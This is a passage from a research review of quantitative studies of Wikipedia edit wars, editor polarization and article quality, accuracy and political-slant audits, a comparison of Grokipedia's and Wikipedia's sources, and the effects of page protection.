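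DeDeo found no unusual turnover among editors when an article switched between peace and war, though one might expect it if newcomers start wars. About 20 percent of the editors active in the 100 edits before a switch were also active in the 100 edits after it, compared with 18 percent at an arbitrary point. Troublemakers did not explain the switches either. An editor with an exceptionally high rate of blocks was the most active person around 212 of the 710 switches to the high-revert state, close to the 208 expected by chance. Spikes in news coverage could account for less than 2 percent of switches. DeDeo suggests that steady turnover might still keep an article near the tipping point between peace and war, so that it can switch without a surge of new people. That would reconcile the model with his findings on turnover, but his data do not test it.

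Rudas, Surányi and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and coping with extremism in an online collaborative environment*, used a version of the model to study minorities with extreme views. Consensus between a large mainstream group and two extreme groups took longer when the extreme groups were small, because the article seldom came close enough to the extremists' views to change them. Temporary bans usually delayed consensus too, by about 10 percent in the settings where it was already slow. But the simulated bans only make an editor miss a turn, so they can't calm anyone down or drive anyone away, as real bans might.

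### Disputes over scientific papers

*M* assigns one number to a whole article, so it does not show what people were fighting about. *Societal Controversies in Wikipedia Articles* (Borra, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that tracks conflict around the links within an article. *Contested Citations* (Yang, Costas and colleagues, 2025) focuses more narrowly on single scientific papers that editors kept adding and removing. It counts a dispute when at least two editors inserted or deleted the same paper's DOI, its permanent identifier, three or more times in total within seven days.

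They searched about 609,000 English articles begun in 2018 or later for disputes, using a public log of citation changes. The log contained many errors, and only 33 of the 100 candidate disputes they checked by hand were genuine. They then compared the article's text before and after each edit and discarded cases where the citation had not actually changed. In a new sample of 100, 88 were genuine. After merging overlapping disputes, they had 2,221 episodes involving 3,514 publications.

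Political science, medicine, history, geography and sociology were among the most contested fields, and mathematics and engineering were the least contested. A political science paper had about three times the odds of being in a dispute as an engineering paper of similar age and citation count. The most contested paper, a 2019 genetics study of ancestry and partner choice in Latin America, appeared in 11 episodes. Editors argued about what it implied for racial and demographic classification, and weighed it against the CIA World Factbook and an opinion survey.

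In nearly every field, the median episode lasted less than a day. Yang and colleagues think the authority of scientific papers may help editors agree quickly, but they note that unresolved disputes may have moved to the talk page, which they did not examine.

Papers that are free to read attracted more disputes soon after publication than papers behind a paywall. According to the study's regression, a free paper has about 1.4 times the odds of being disputed that a paywalled one has a year after publication, and the difference disappears after about five and a half years. This may be because editors can only challenge a source they can read, or because free papers more often deal with controversial subjects.

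Few of the articles with many citation disputes were also among those with the highest *M*. This is partly because the *M* rankings used data from 2010 and the citation study began with articles created in 2018.

### What reverts miss

Matching fingerprints finds only exact restorations of an earlier version. When Karl replaced Ruth's sentence with his own in a single edit, the resulting text matched no earlier version, so the program would have missed the revert. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) lists two other kinds of revert that researchers have used: partial reverts, which remove some of an edit, and reverts that editors announce in their edit summaries.

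Other edits look hostile only out of context. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, point out that an editor who deletes a passage about a controversy may be moving it to its own article, or taking it out until someone finds better sources.

Editors can also fight on the talk page without reverting anything. On English Wikipedia, talk page length has a correlation of 0.54 with *M*, but Hungarian editors mostly fight in the article itself, with little discussion. Rudas and colleagues found that among 13 language editions, those with more talk per edit tended to have more reverts. People have more to talk about when they disagree, so this doesn't show that talking makes things worse.

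Some researchers therefore find disputes by the labels that editors attach to them. *A Piece of My Mind* (2016) drew on 19,071 talk pages of articles that editors had tagged as disputed. Tags also miss some disputes. Yasseri and colleagues noticed that the heavily disputed articles on Gdansk and euthanasia had none. *I Beg to Differ* (2021) used 201 disagreements that had gone to the dispute resolution noticeboard, and treated disagreements that had not gone there as more constructive. The researchers read 35 cases and agreed with this label in only 25. Editors may not take a dispute to the noticeboard because they don't know about it or don't think it's worth the trouble.

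Editors who leave silently are even harder to detect. Johnson and colleagues note that the most biased contributors tend to drop out as an article becomes more moderate. If Ruth wins the dispute over the UN article only because Karl gives up, *M* stops rising, just as it would if she had persuaded him.

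## Studies relating disagreement among editors to article quality

A high controversy score shows that editors fought over an article, but not whether the fight made the article better or worse. To study this, researchers compare large numbers of articles to see whether those with more disagreement, or with a wider mix of editors, get higher quality grades. The main study of political disagreement is *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019), which covers about 233,000 articles on English Wikipedia. Its main finding is that articles tend to have higher grades when their editors' political leanings are more spread out.

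### How the study scored editors and articles

Shi and colleagues selected 10,038 articles filed under American liberalism in Wikipedia's categories, such as the one on the New Deal coalition, and 10,909 filed under American conservatism. They added 162,085 articles on social issues and 49,995 on science.

An editor's leaning depends on where she has added text. With *X* for the number of bytes she has added to conservative articles (a byte is roughly one character) and *K* for the number she has added to liberal and conservative articles together, her score is

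p = (X + a) / (K + a + b)

The constants *a* and *b* pull the scores of people who have written little about politics toward the middle. Shi and colleagues then rescaled the scores to run from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). If both constants were 1,000, someone who had added 9,000 bytes to conservative articles and 1,000 to liberal ones would score 0.67, while someone who had added only 100 bytes, split in the same proportion, would score 0.04.

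An article's team polarization is the variance of its editors' scores, meaning their average squared distance from the team's mean. A team split evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 has a polarization of 0.09, and one split evenly between −1 and 1 has a polarization of 1.

The researchers measured article quality with a program developed at the Wikimedia Foundation that imitates editors' own ratings. It uses only an article's content to assign it to one of six classes, from "stub" up to "featured article". They then used a regression to relate these classes to polarization, controlling for the article's length, the number of edits, the number of editors, the editors' average experience, and how far the team's average leaning was from neutral.

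### A large odds ratio and a small effect

More polarized teams had better-graded articles in all three subjects. The table's fourth column gives the factor by which the odds of a higher class rise with each unit of polarization, and the last column gives the factor for a rise of 0.048, the standard deviation of polarization across all the articles.

| Subject | Average polarization, stubs | Average polarization, featured articles | Odds ratio per unit | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
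|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.042 | 0.102 | 18.57 | 1.15 |
| Social issues | 0.066 | 0.093 | 2.06 | 1.04 |
| Science | 0.060 | 0.090 | 1.90 | 1.03 |

The figure of 18.57 is for an increase of one whole unit in polarization, which is the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and one split between the two ends of the scale. The average team had a polarization of 0.074, and the most polarized team reached only 0.822. About 12 percent of the graded political articles were in the top three classes. An increase of one unit would raise a 12 percent chance of being in those classes to 72 percent, while an increase of one standard deviation would raise it to less than 14 percent.

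This reading assumes that the regression used the raw variance, and the significance levels in Shi and colleagues' 2017 preprint suggest that it did. The preprint's odds ratio for science, 1.79, is significant at the 1 percent level but not at the 0.1 percent level. With about 50,000 articles, an odds ratio that large per standard deviation would easily have been significant at the 0.1 percent level.

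The odds ratio also depends on how articles are scored. The article on Ronald Reagan counts as conservative, although people of all leanings edit it. As a check, Shi and colleagues let each article's score depend on who edited it, which lowered Reagan's from 1 to 0.014, and then recalculated the editors' scores. The odds ratio for political articles rose to 47.65. This probably doesn't mean the effect is stronger, because article scores closer to zero also pull editors' scores toward zero, which makes one unit an even bigger step.

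The same check also weakened the original finding that articles had lower grades when their editors leaned to one side on average. With the recalculated scores, this relationship was no longer statistically significant in any of the three subjects.

Before any controls, average polarization among political articles rises from stubs to B-class articles, the fourth of the six quality classes, and then levels off at about 0.10, so it does not distinguish B-class articles from those in the top two classes. The preprint also reports a test of whether too much polarization lowers quality. The level estimated to be best for quality was higher than that of 95 percent of teams, and there was no clear pattern among the remaining 5 percent.

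### What the scores leave out

The leaning scores reflect what people write about, which can differ from what they believe. A liberal who spent years adding criticism to the article on Reagan would score as a conservative.

To see how well the scores match people's politics, Shi and colleagues sent a survey to 500 editors in 2017, and 118 replied. More than half lived outside the United States. Excluding them and the Americans who identified with neither party left 28 people, whose scores had a correlation of 0.35 with their party identification. Someone using the scores to tell a random Democrat from a random Republican would be right 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.64. In a second survey, which asked 41 Americans how liberal or conservative they were, the correlation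 was 0.25.

Only editors who have edited political articles have scores, and they make up 4.3 percent of the editors of science articles and 1.5 percent of the editors of social issues articles. But when the researchers included only people who had edited both politics and science, their estimates changed by less than 4 percent.

A team can also have a high variance without having two sides. Nine editors at 0 and one at 1 have a polarization of 0.09, the same as five at −0.3 and five at 0.3, but the first team has one conservative and no liberals. Controlling for the team's average leaning only partly corrects for this. Because people who write little about politics score near 0, a high variance may only mean that an article has attracted committed political writers, who might improve it with or without an opponent.

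The program's quality grades are also imperfect, matching the class chosen by human raters 62.9 percent of the time and falling within one class of it 90.7 percent of the time. Random mistakes would tend to hide a link between polarization and quality, so they are unlikely to explain the finding.

A bigger problem is that this grade, like other quality grades, doesn't measure accuracy. In Nautilus' *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Misha Teplitskiy, who co-wrote the study, explained that the grade reflects Wikipedians' desire for articles that are readable, comprehensive, well sourced, pitched at the right level and linked to other material. Finding errors or slant requires auditing the articles themselves.

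### What polarized teams do on talk pages

Shi and colleagues examined 205,744 talk pages to see how mixed teams might produce better articles. They measured the amount of discussion, the range of topics, the variety of distinctive words, and the number of times editors mentioned a policy or guideline. A program trained to detect harassment rated how hostile the comments were. The researchers then fitted a model in which polarization affects these five features, which in turn affect quality.

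| Feature of the talk page | In more polarized teams | Share of the modeled effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Range of topics | Narrower | 37% |
| Hostility | Lower | 22% |
| Amount of discussion | Larger | 20% |
| Variety of wording | Greater | 16% |
| Mentions of policies and guidelines | More frequent | 6% |

According to the preprint, the most polarized third of teams covered a 5.6 percent narrower range of topics than the least polarized third and used 23.4 percent more varied wording. Editors with different politics apparently spend more time on a few disputed points and describe them in competing terms.

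The shares in the table are much less certain than they look. The model allows polarization to affect quality only through the talk page, so the five shares must add up to the whole effect, even if part of it comes from something else. The model also fits the data rather poorly, scoring 0.78 on a common index of fit where researchers usually hope for at least 0.90. Some of the underlying links are also tiny. For example, the plain correlation between polarization and hostility is −0.05.

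James Evans, another coauthor, said in the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds* that Wikipedia works because people can appeal to its guidelines, and that a community without such laws could become toxic. Mentions of policy make up the smallest share of the modeled effect, but this doesn't refute him, because the same rules apply to every article on English Wikipedia and editors may follow them without mentioning them. Testing his claim would require comparing English Wikipedia with a community that has different rules.

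In the survey, one editor recalled an argument over the word "refugee" that legal arguments had settled, and another said that an intense conflict had left an article about homosexuality in a better state. Shi and colleagues report that conflicts were more bitter and often ended in bans when a lone editor took on a like-minded group that maintained an article. These are only anecdotes, but they fit the earlier formal result that advocates need to be fairly evenly matched, because a lone editor who is banned can't supply the evidence that the group leaves out.

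### More editors, more coordination

Mixed teams are often large, and size has effects of its own. Kittur and Kraut (2008), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia*, found that additional editors improved an article only if the group coordinated well, and otherwise made it worse. Editors can coordinate by discussing their plans, or by having a few people do most of the writing while the rest make smaller changes. Having a few people do most of the work helped more when an article had many editors, but the benefit of discussion did not grow in the same way.

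The regressions by Shi and colleagues show a similar pattern. Among articles with the same length and number of edits, those with more editors had lower grades. This may be because each editor made fewer edits on average.

Anand and colleagues, in contrast, found higher quality in articles where ownership of the text was spread more evenly among editors. Both results can be true, since Kittur and Kraut looked at who did the work, while Anand and colleagues looked at whose sentences stayed in the article. Neither result is enough to conclude that an article needs as many active disputants as possible.

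### Arguments about content and arguments about people

Unlike these studies, *Information Quality in Wikipedia* (Arazy, Nov and colleagues, 2011) measured how much the editors of an article disagreed. It covered 96 articles chosen at random within broad subject areas. Three readers rated how much disagreement about content there was on each talk page. Three senior librarians judged the articles' accuracy, completeness, objectivity and presentation, using student reports that compared the articles with other sources, and then agreed on a single grade from 1 to 7 for each article. This grade reflects accuracy better than the program's grade does, although it still mixes accuracy with other qualities.

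In groups of average diversity, higher levels of conflict were associated with lower article quality after adjusting for the number of editors, the article's length and age, and the mix of people in the group. Without these adjustments, conflict and quality had a positive correlation of 0.24, but articles with many editors had more conflict and also tended to be better.

The effect of conflict depended on how diverse the group was. Arazy and colleagues counted a group as diverse if its members had edited few other articles in common. Diverse groups produced worse articles than uniform ones when there was little conflict, but better ones when there was a lot. The researchers favor the explanation that people who know different things learn from arguing because they have to re-examine their assumptions. People with the same background have less to gain from a dispute but still spend time and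 effort on it.

The study has two weaknesses. Most of the articles were calm, with an average conflict rating of about 2 out of 7, so the study provides little evidence about edit wars. The measure of diversity also depends on the size of the group. This measure is the share of empty cells in a grid with one row for each editor and one column for each other article that any of them has edited. If no two editors overlap, the share is 80 percent for a group of five and 98 percent for a group of 49. The researchers controlled for the number of editors, but perhaps not well enough to rule out that conflict is simply less harmful in larger groups.

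Groups with more administrators and other highly active editors had less conflict, but their articles were worse, other things being equal. This may be because people who edit many articles know less about each subject than people who edit only one.

In *Stay on the Wikipedia task* (2013), Arazy and other researchers asked when a disagreement about content stops being useful. Studies of teams have consistently found that personal conflict and conflict over procedure hurt performance, but their results for conflict over the task itself are mixed. The researchers suspected that the results are mixed because many disputes start out about the task and then become personal or procedural.

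If Karl objects that no source connects the wars with the UN's record, he and Ruth are disagreeing about content. The disagreement becomes personal if he calls her a propagandist, and procedural if they start arguing about whether she should have opened a request for comment. Another study, of 96 articles, found that disagreements did damage when they escalated in either of these ways.

This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that better articles have more mentions of policy on their talk pages. But they only counted mentions, so they did not distinguish arguments about content, such as citing the ban on original research to show what is wrong with Ruth's sentence, from arguments about procedure, such as citing a rule to have her comment struck out.

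### When editors form camps

Other work links polarization to worse articles, but it defines polarization by how editors treat each other. In *Team diversity, polarization, and productivity in online peer-production*, Lerner and Lomi looked at which editors undo or restore each other's edits. They call a team polarized if its members treat an enemy's enemy as a friend, which tends to sort them into two camps. In an earlier study, the same researchers compared featured articles with a similar number of non-featured articles that matched them in length, age, number of edits and other respects. The non-featured articles tended to have more polarized teams.

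Their newer analysis suggests that camps do less harm if the team is diverse, meaning its main contributors usually work on different articles. Across about 4.2 million articles, diverse teams were also more likely to have produced a featured article. Editors whose own interests were spread across unrelated subjects were less likely to have produced one.

Wikipedia's criteria for featured articles may explain part of the link between camps and lower quality. A featured article must be stable, so two camps that keep undoing each other's work can prevent a well-written article from being featured.

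The results of Lerner and Lomi and of Shi and colleagues can both be right, because the two studies define polarization differently. Shi and colleagues define it by the editors' politics, so a team of liberals and conservatives counts as polarized even if everyone argues case by case. For Lerner and Lomi, a team is polarized if its editors split into opposing camps, even if they share the same politics and are feuding over how to spell a city's name.

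Groups of editors with varied interests also seem to do more work. Ren, Chen and Riedl (2016) studied 648 WikiProjects, groups of editors who look after the articles on one subject. As Lerner and Lomi summarize the results, projects whose members had more varied interests made more edits, while a mix of newcomers and veterans helped up to a point and then hurt. But an edit doesn't necessarily improve an article, and an edit war would also raise the count.

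### Why causation remains unproved

Better articles tend to come from groups that argue about content and whose members differ in knowledge or politics, while worse articles tend to come from groups with personal attacks, quarrels over procedure and fixed camps. These findings don't show that an editor should recruit an opponent to improve an article.

The importance of a subject may explain part of the link between polarization and quality, because important subjects attract editors from across the political spectrum as well as skilled writers, plentiful sources and readers who report mistakes. Controlling for length and for the numbers of edits and editors removes some of this effect, but an article on a major event differs from one on a minor magazine in other ways. Administrators also often protect contentious articles, which might by itself explain the higher quality, but when Shi and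 colleagues took protection into account, their estimate for polarization hardly changed.

Editors also choose which articles to work on. People who stay to argue with political opponents may be unusually patient or well informed, and a group of opponents chosen at random might do much worse. Shi and colleagues concede this in their preprint, but argue that the choice is limited because Wikipedia has only one article on each topic. A person who wants to change what the public reads there about climate change has to deal with whoever else edits that article. But she can still give up, and the survey respondents often found arguing with stubborn partisans unpleasant.

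The direction of cause and effect is uncertain as well. Shi and colleagues compared the polarization of everyone who had edited an article up to December 2016 with the article's quality on that date, so their data don't show whether the team became polarized before the article improved. A good article on a prominent subject might attract editors from both sides. A dispute may also turn personal because the article is poor and editors can't agree on how to fix it.

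Counting everyone who ever edited an article includes people who have left. If Karl gives up on the UN article after a month and Ruth rewrites it alone for the next five years, his score still adds to the article's polarization. The article then counts as the work of a mixed team, even though Ruth had no opponent for nearly all of that time.

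## Checks of Wikipedia articles for accuracy and political slant

Researchers have checked Wikipedia articles for errors and slant by comparing them with specialists' judgments, other encyclopedias and politicians' speeches.

### Expert checks for errors

*Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, published in the journal Nature in December 2005, is the best-known comparison. Nature's journalists sent specialists pairs of articles on the same scientific subject, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. In 42 usable reviews, the specialists counted 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. They also found four serious errors in the articles from each encyclopedia.

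Britannica objected in 2006 that Nature had sent some reviewers extracts, or text from other Britannica publications, instead of complete encyclopedia articles. It also objected that Nature had not checked whether the reviewers were right, and noted that Wikipedia had a third more errors even by Nature's count. Nature refused to retract the study. The complaint about extracts is partly fair, because the study counted omissions as errors and an extract leaves out part of the article. The totals probably show only that the two encyclopedias were in the same range of accuracy on science in 2005.

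The results of later audits have differed by subject. Rector (2008) compared nine history articles with Britannica and two specialist reference works, and judged Wikipedia 80 percent accurate and the others 95 to 96 percent. Rajagopalan and colleagues (2011) checked articles on ten kinds of cancer against textbooks. They found that less than 2 percent of the information was wrong, about the same as in a professionally maintained database, though both sources covered controversial questions about treatment in little depth.

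None of these audits sorted articles by how much editors had fought over them, so they can't show whether contested articles contain more or fewer errors than quiet ones. The nearest evidence is a study by Arazy and colleagues in which librarians graded 96 articles, but most of those articles had little conflict and the grade covered more than accuracy. The missing comparison is a serious gap in any argument from Wikipedia to AI debate, since a debate is supposed to produce a correct verdict.

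Filling the gap would be hard, because experts often disagree about the same things as editors. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, describe their study as the first to compare, on contested subjects, an encyclopedia written by a crowd with one written by experts. They measured political slant instead of accuracy, so they did not have to decide who was right.

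### Counting partisan phrases

Greenstein and Zhu took their measure from a 2010 study of newspapers by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who searched the 2005 Congressional Record for phrases that distinguish Democrats from Republicans. Democrats were more likely to say "trade deficit" and "war in Iraq", while Republicans were more likely to say "illegal immigration" and "border security". Each of the 1,000 phrases they chose has a value that reflects how strongly it leans. Greenstein and Zhu used these values to calculate each article's slant. The slant is negative if the article's language leans Democratic and positive if it leans Republican. They define an article's bias as the absolute value of its slant.

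A score of zero can mean that phrases from the two sides cancel out, or that the article contains none of them. Johnson and colleagues point out that about 60 percent of Wikipedia's articles on American politics had no matching phrase.

The score also partly reflects an article's subject. "Civil rights" counts as a Democratic phrase, and almost any article about civil rights will use it. Articles on that subject leaned Democratic in both encyclopedias, with an average slant of −0.15 in Wikipedia and −0.11 in Britannica. Comparing two articles on the same topic removes much of this problem.

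A slant score of zero marks the midpoint between the parties' vocabularies in 2005, which is not the same as neutrality as Wikipedia defines it. If most good sources on a subject favor one party's terms, an article that follows the neutrality policy will score as slanted.

### Wikipedia and Britannica on the same political topics

Greenstein and Zhu matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on American politics with Britannica articles on the same topics, all collected on one day in June 2012.

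| Average per article | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Partisan phrases | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of articles with any partisan phrase | 73% | 34% |
| Slant | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Bias per 1,000 words | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Wikipedia was slightly more Democratic than Britannica and had twice the bias. In most subjects, the difference in slant was not statistically significant. The largest significant difference was in articles about government, where slant averaged −0.14 in Wikipedia and −0.05 in Britannica.

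Much of the difference in bias comes from length. A longer article has more chances to include a partisan phrase, and adjusting for length shrinks the gap from 0.07 to 0.02. The table also supports this explanation. Wikipedia's articles more often contained a partisan phrase, but among articles with one, the average bias was about 0.2 for both encyclopedias. That figure is the average bias of all articles divided by the share with a partisan phrase, since articles without one have a bias of zero.

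Wikipedia had less bias per word than Britannica. This isn't strong evidence in Wikipedia's favor, because the bias score can't exceed about 0.6 however long an article is, so dividing by length makes long articles look less biased. Dividing by length also gives great weight to very short articles. A 70-word entry with a single strongly partisan phrase can have more than fifty times the average bias per word of Britannica's articles.

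Greenstein and Zhu also found that Wikipedia articles with more revisions had less bias, and that the most heavily revised ones hardly differed from their Britannica counterparts. But the effect was small. Doubling the number of revisions, which already averaged 1,924 per article, was associated with a bias 0.01 lower, while doubling the length was associated with a bias 0.02 higher. An article that doubled in both would be expected to end up slightly more biased.

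The results held when the researchers kept only the 638 phrases that have a substitute with a different political lean, such as "death tax", which can be replaced with "estate tax". They also held for the 2,855 topics that Britannica covered in its 2001 edition, before its writers could have reacted to Wikipedia.

These figures compare different articles on a single day, so they don't show whether the same article improves as people revise it. *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2012), an earlier study of 28,382 articles by the same two researchers, found that articles with more contributors were more neutral, but that most articles received little attention and moved only mildly from their initial slant. Wikipedia's political coverage as a whole leaned Democratic in its first years but lost most of that slant within a decade. Johnson and colleagues attribute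 the change mainly to new articles that filled gaps in coverage. These new articles help someone who reads widely, but a person who looks up one article usually still gets most of the slant its first authors gave it.

### Whether slanted editors met opponents and changed

Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2016), in *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators*, used the same phrases to score editors by comparing an article's slant before and after each edit. Replacing "death tax" with "estate tax", for example, moves an article in a Democratic direction. An editor's slant is the average change across all her edits. The study covered about 70,000 articles on American politics and 2.9 million contributors, of whom 93 percent had a slant of zero.

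Greenstein and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors tended to edit articles that leaned toward the other party. The more Republican an article's language was, the more Democratic its next editor tended to be. This held for the most active tenth of contributors and, more strongly, for people who made only one edit.

Part of this pattern may come from how the study scored edits. An article full of Republican phrases has few Democratic ones to remove, so almost any large deletion counts as a Democratic edit, even when a vandal blanks the page. Vandalism might also help explain why the pattern was stronger among people who edited only once.

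The researchers also found that editors became more moderate. Those who leaned to one side in the first half of their time on Wikipedia had a more than 70 percent chance of counting as neutral in the second half. Editors who had worked on more slanted articles moderated faster. The scoring again exaggerates the change, because most edits add or remove no partisan phrase. An editor can count as a Republican because of one edit in her first year and as neutral later without having changed her mind. Averaged over all contributors, the distance from neutral fell by only 0.0002 a year, although this figure includes the great majority who had no slant to begin with.

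Articles can become more moderate because slanted editors change how they write, or because they write less and others replace them. *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* (2021), a later paper by the same three researchers, attributes 80 to 90 percent of the moderation in content to changes in who took part, and the rest to editors moderating their own contributions. Meeting extreme opponents seems to have contributed to both changes.

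Opponents on Wikipedia do meet, but they rarely seem to persuade each other. The paper cautiously advises managers of similar projects to let the most biased contributors leave, if more moderate people can replace them. An article may become fairer if partisans on both sides leave and moderates take over, but if only one side leaves, the errors are likely to become one-sided, as in the formal model of mismatched advocates.

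### The dispute over political bias

Critics have long accused Wikipedia of favoring the left, and recent studies have looked for evidence in its wording and sources. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2024) used a language model to rate the sentiment of passages that mention public figures. Names associated with the American right tended to appear in more negative passages than names associated with the left. The difference was mild to moderate and did not appear for British members of Parliament.

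Johnson and colleagues don't discuss Rozado's report in their 2025 recommendations on neutrality research, but they give a general reason for caution about this method. Sentiment analysis usually can't tell a neutral description of something bad from a hostile description of something ordinary. A plain statement that a senator went to prison will score as negative. A gap between the parties could therefore come from slanted wording, slanted decisions about what to include, or what the politicians did. The researchers suggest using sentiment only in closely matched comparisons, such as between an article's wording and that of the sources it cites. They also warn that it's uncertain how well language models can assess neutrality, because nearly all of them were trained on Wikipedia.

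Other studies examine which news outlets editors cite. Yang and Colavizza's *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* found a moderate but systematic preference for outlets with liberal audiences. Johnson and colleagues note that only 16.6 percent of the 29 million citations in that study could be matched to a score for political leaning. The finding may be right about news outlets but weak evidence about articles that rely mostly on books and journals.

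Agarwal, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Wikipedia and Westminster*, examined citations in the articles on all 650 British members of Parliament elected in 2017. They labeled the 50 most-cited news sites as left, center or right. Of the citations to left- or right-leaning sites, 70 percent went to left-leaning ones in the median article on a Labour member, compared with 40 percent in the median article on a Conservative. About 83 percent of the sentences that needed a citation had one, with no significant difference between the parties.

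It is hard to know what such a pattern means for readers, because a slanted source doesn't always produce a slanted article. An article about a Conservative politician might cite The Guardian for criticism of him or for the date of his election. Johnson and colleagues add that partisan news outlets often show their bias more by attacking the other side than by praising their own, and that Wikipedia's editors are quick to tone down negative material about politicians.

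Most importantly, the researchers distinguish bias in the available sources from bias in how editors choose among them. Suppose that 70 percent of the reliable reporting on a subject comes from left-leaning outlets. An article that takes 70 percent of its citations from those outlets follows the neutrality policy, but one that takes 90 percent does not. If a study reports only the article's share, readers can't tell these cases apart. The distinction is sound even though four of the five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which has an interest in how such studies turn out.

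This does not rule out bias in Wikipedia, though, because editors also decide which outlets count as reliable, and a lean in those decisions would shift the baseline. Coverage of a subject can also be slanted even when every article is fair. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a topic where only one side's scandals get their own articles. The evidence to date suggests a modest lean to the left in wording and news sourcing on American politics, but it does not show how much of that lean comes from editors and how much from the sources available to them.

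### Errors that opponents share

Some faults in an article will remain however much its editors argue. A political slant in the sources is one example, because both sides have to argue from those same sources. Opposing editors can also miss ordinary factual errors.

Ruth and Karl care about whether the UN's record looks good or bad, so they may have no motive to look for errors that don't affect this. If the article gives the wrong year for the founding of a UN agency, correcting it helps neither of them. They can argue for months about words like "but" and "only" without anyone checking the year.

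Editors may also have a motive to expose a mistake but not the knowledge to spot it. If some of the 160 wars were counted twice in the source, Karl would gain from pointing this out, but he took the number from the same source as Ruth and has never doubted it. A second editor helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each overlooks a given error 30 percent of the time, both will miss it 9 percent of the time when their oversights are independent, but nearly 30 percent of the time when they overlook it because they trust the same book.

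Agreement between opponents is therefore good evidence about a point if one of them would have gained by objecting and knew enough to do so, and weak evidence otherwise. Milgrom and Roberts's result on competing informants also depends on motive and knowledge. Two copies of one AI model may lack the knowledge to object more often than two people do, since they have learned the same mistakes from the same data.

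A slant score won't reveal shared errors either. Programs trained on editors' corrections to detect biased wording have a similar weakness, because they mainly learn the kinds of bias that editors already notice.

### An encyclopedia without talk pages

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, which he presented as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and chooses their sources. Readers can suggest corrections, but they can't edit the text, and there are no talk pages for debating it.

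In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) compared the sources cited in 1,000 Grokipedia articles with those cited in the Wikipedia articles on the same topics. They chose the topics from Wikipedia's most frequently revised articles and collected both versions in September 2026. Grokipedia's articles were longer on average (about 11,800 words, compared with 10,200 for Wikipedia's) but had fewer citations per 1,000 words (22, compared with 34).

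Academic sources made up 27 percent of Wikipedia's citations and about 10 percent of Grokipedia's. News reports made up 44 percent of Wikipedia's and 31 percent of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to publications of advocacy groups and think tanks was 2.7 times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and the share to user-generated material, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as large. The difference in academic sources was smallest in science and technology, where they made up 35 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 25 percent of Grokipedia's. It was larger in history and society, at 36 and 14 percent. Grokipedia cited itself 269 times, in 29 of the 1,000 articles.

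Despite these average differences, the two articles in a typical pair drew on much the same mix of source types. A smaller number of pairs, such as those on the Holocaust and George Washington, differed sharply. Another study, by Triedman and Mantzarlis, found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's. The results may differ because Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work instead of the site that hosts it. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and most of these count as academic only if the book itself is classified. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that Grokipedia more often cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, though that standard favors Wikipedia.

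Mehdizadeh and colleagues used a language model for the classification, and it agreed with a second model on 82 percent of a test sample. Where the two models disagreed, human coders mostly disagreed as well, so the boundaries between some categories, such as news and opinion, are uncertain. Such errors are less likely to explain the large difference in academic sources.

The type of source doesn't show whether a claim is true. Mehdizadeh and colleagues did not check whether all the cited works exist or whether they support the sentences that cite them. They review other comparisons of the two encyclopedias, which cover wording, political framing and the reliability of sources. In one of these, Vlahos and colleagues found more ideological bias in Grokipedia's biographies of politicians than in Wikipedia's, but they used language models as the judges. None of these studies had experts count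 factual errors, as Nature did in 2005, so they don't show which encyclopedia is more accurate.

Even counting the errors in Wikipedia and Grokipedia would not isolate the effect of having editors argue, because the two differ in who writes them, what instructions the writers follow and how they find sources. Many early Grokipedia articles were also copied or adapted from Wikipedia, so they reflect the results of earlier disputes there. Grokipedia has influenced Wikipedia too. In a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, Leung and Strumpf found that people edited an article more after Grokipedia published its own version, especially if the two versions were very different.

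## Studies of the rules that govern disputes

Wikipedia and Grokipedia differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one rule. The best test of a rule would be to apply it to a random selection of disputes and see whether those articles turned out better than the rest. Researchers have instead had to study decisions that administrators and editors made for their own reasons, so how much a study shows depends largely on how well it corrects for the lack of random assignment.

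### Page protection

Administrators protect pages that are in trouble, so protected articles would differ from other articles even if protection did nothing. Any editor can ask administrators to protect a page, and *Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) compares protected articles with articles whose requests were declined. Somebody thought those articles needed protection too, but they didn't get any. Between 2012 and 2023, administrators on English Wikipedia granted about 66 percent of requests and declined 20 percent. In most of the remaining cases, they had already protected the page or they took action against particular users instead.

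The researchers paired articles that administrators had protected after a request with articles that administrators had declined to protect. The articles in each pair had the same broad topics and were close in quality, length, number of previous edits, and number of edits and reverts in the hour, day and week before the request. The researchers followed the resulting 24,154 pairs for 13 weeks.

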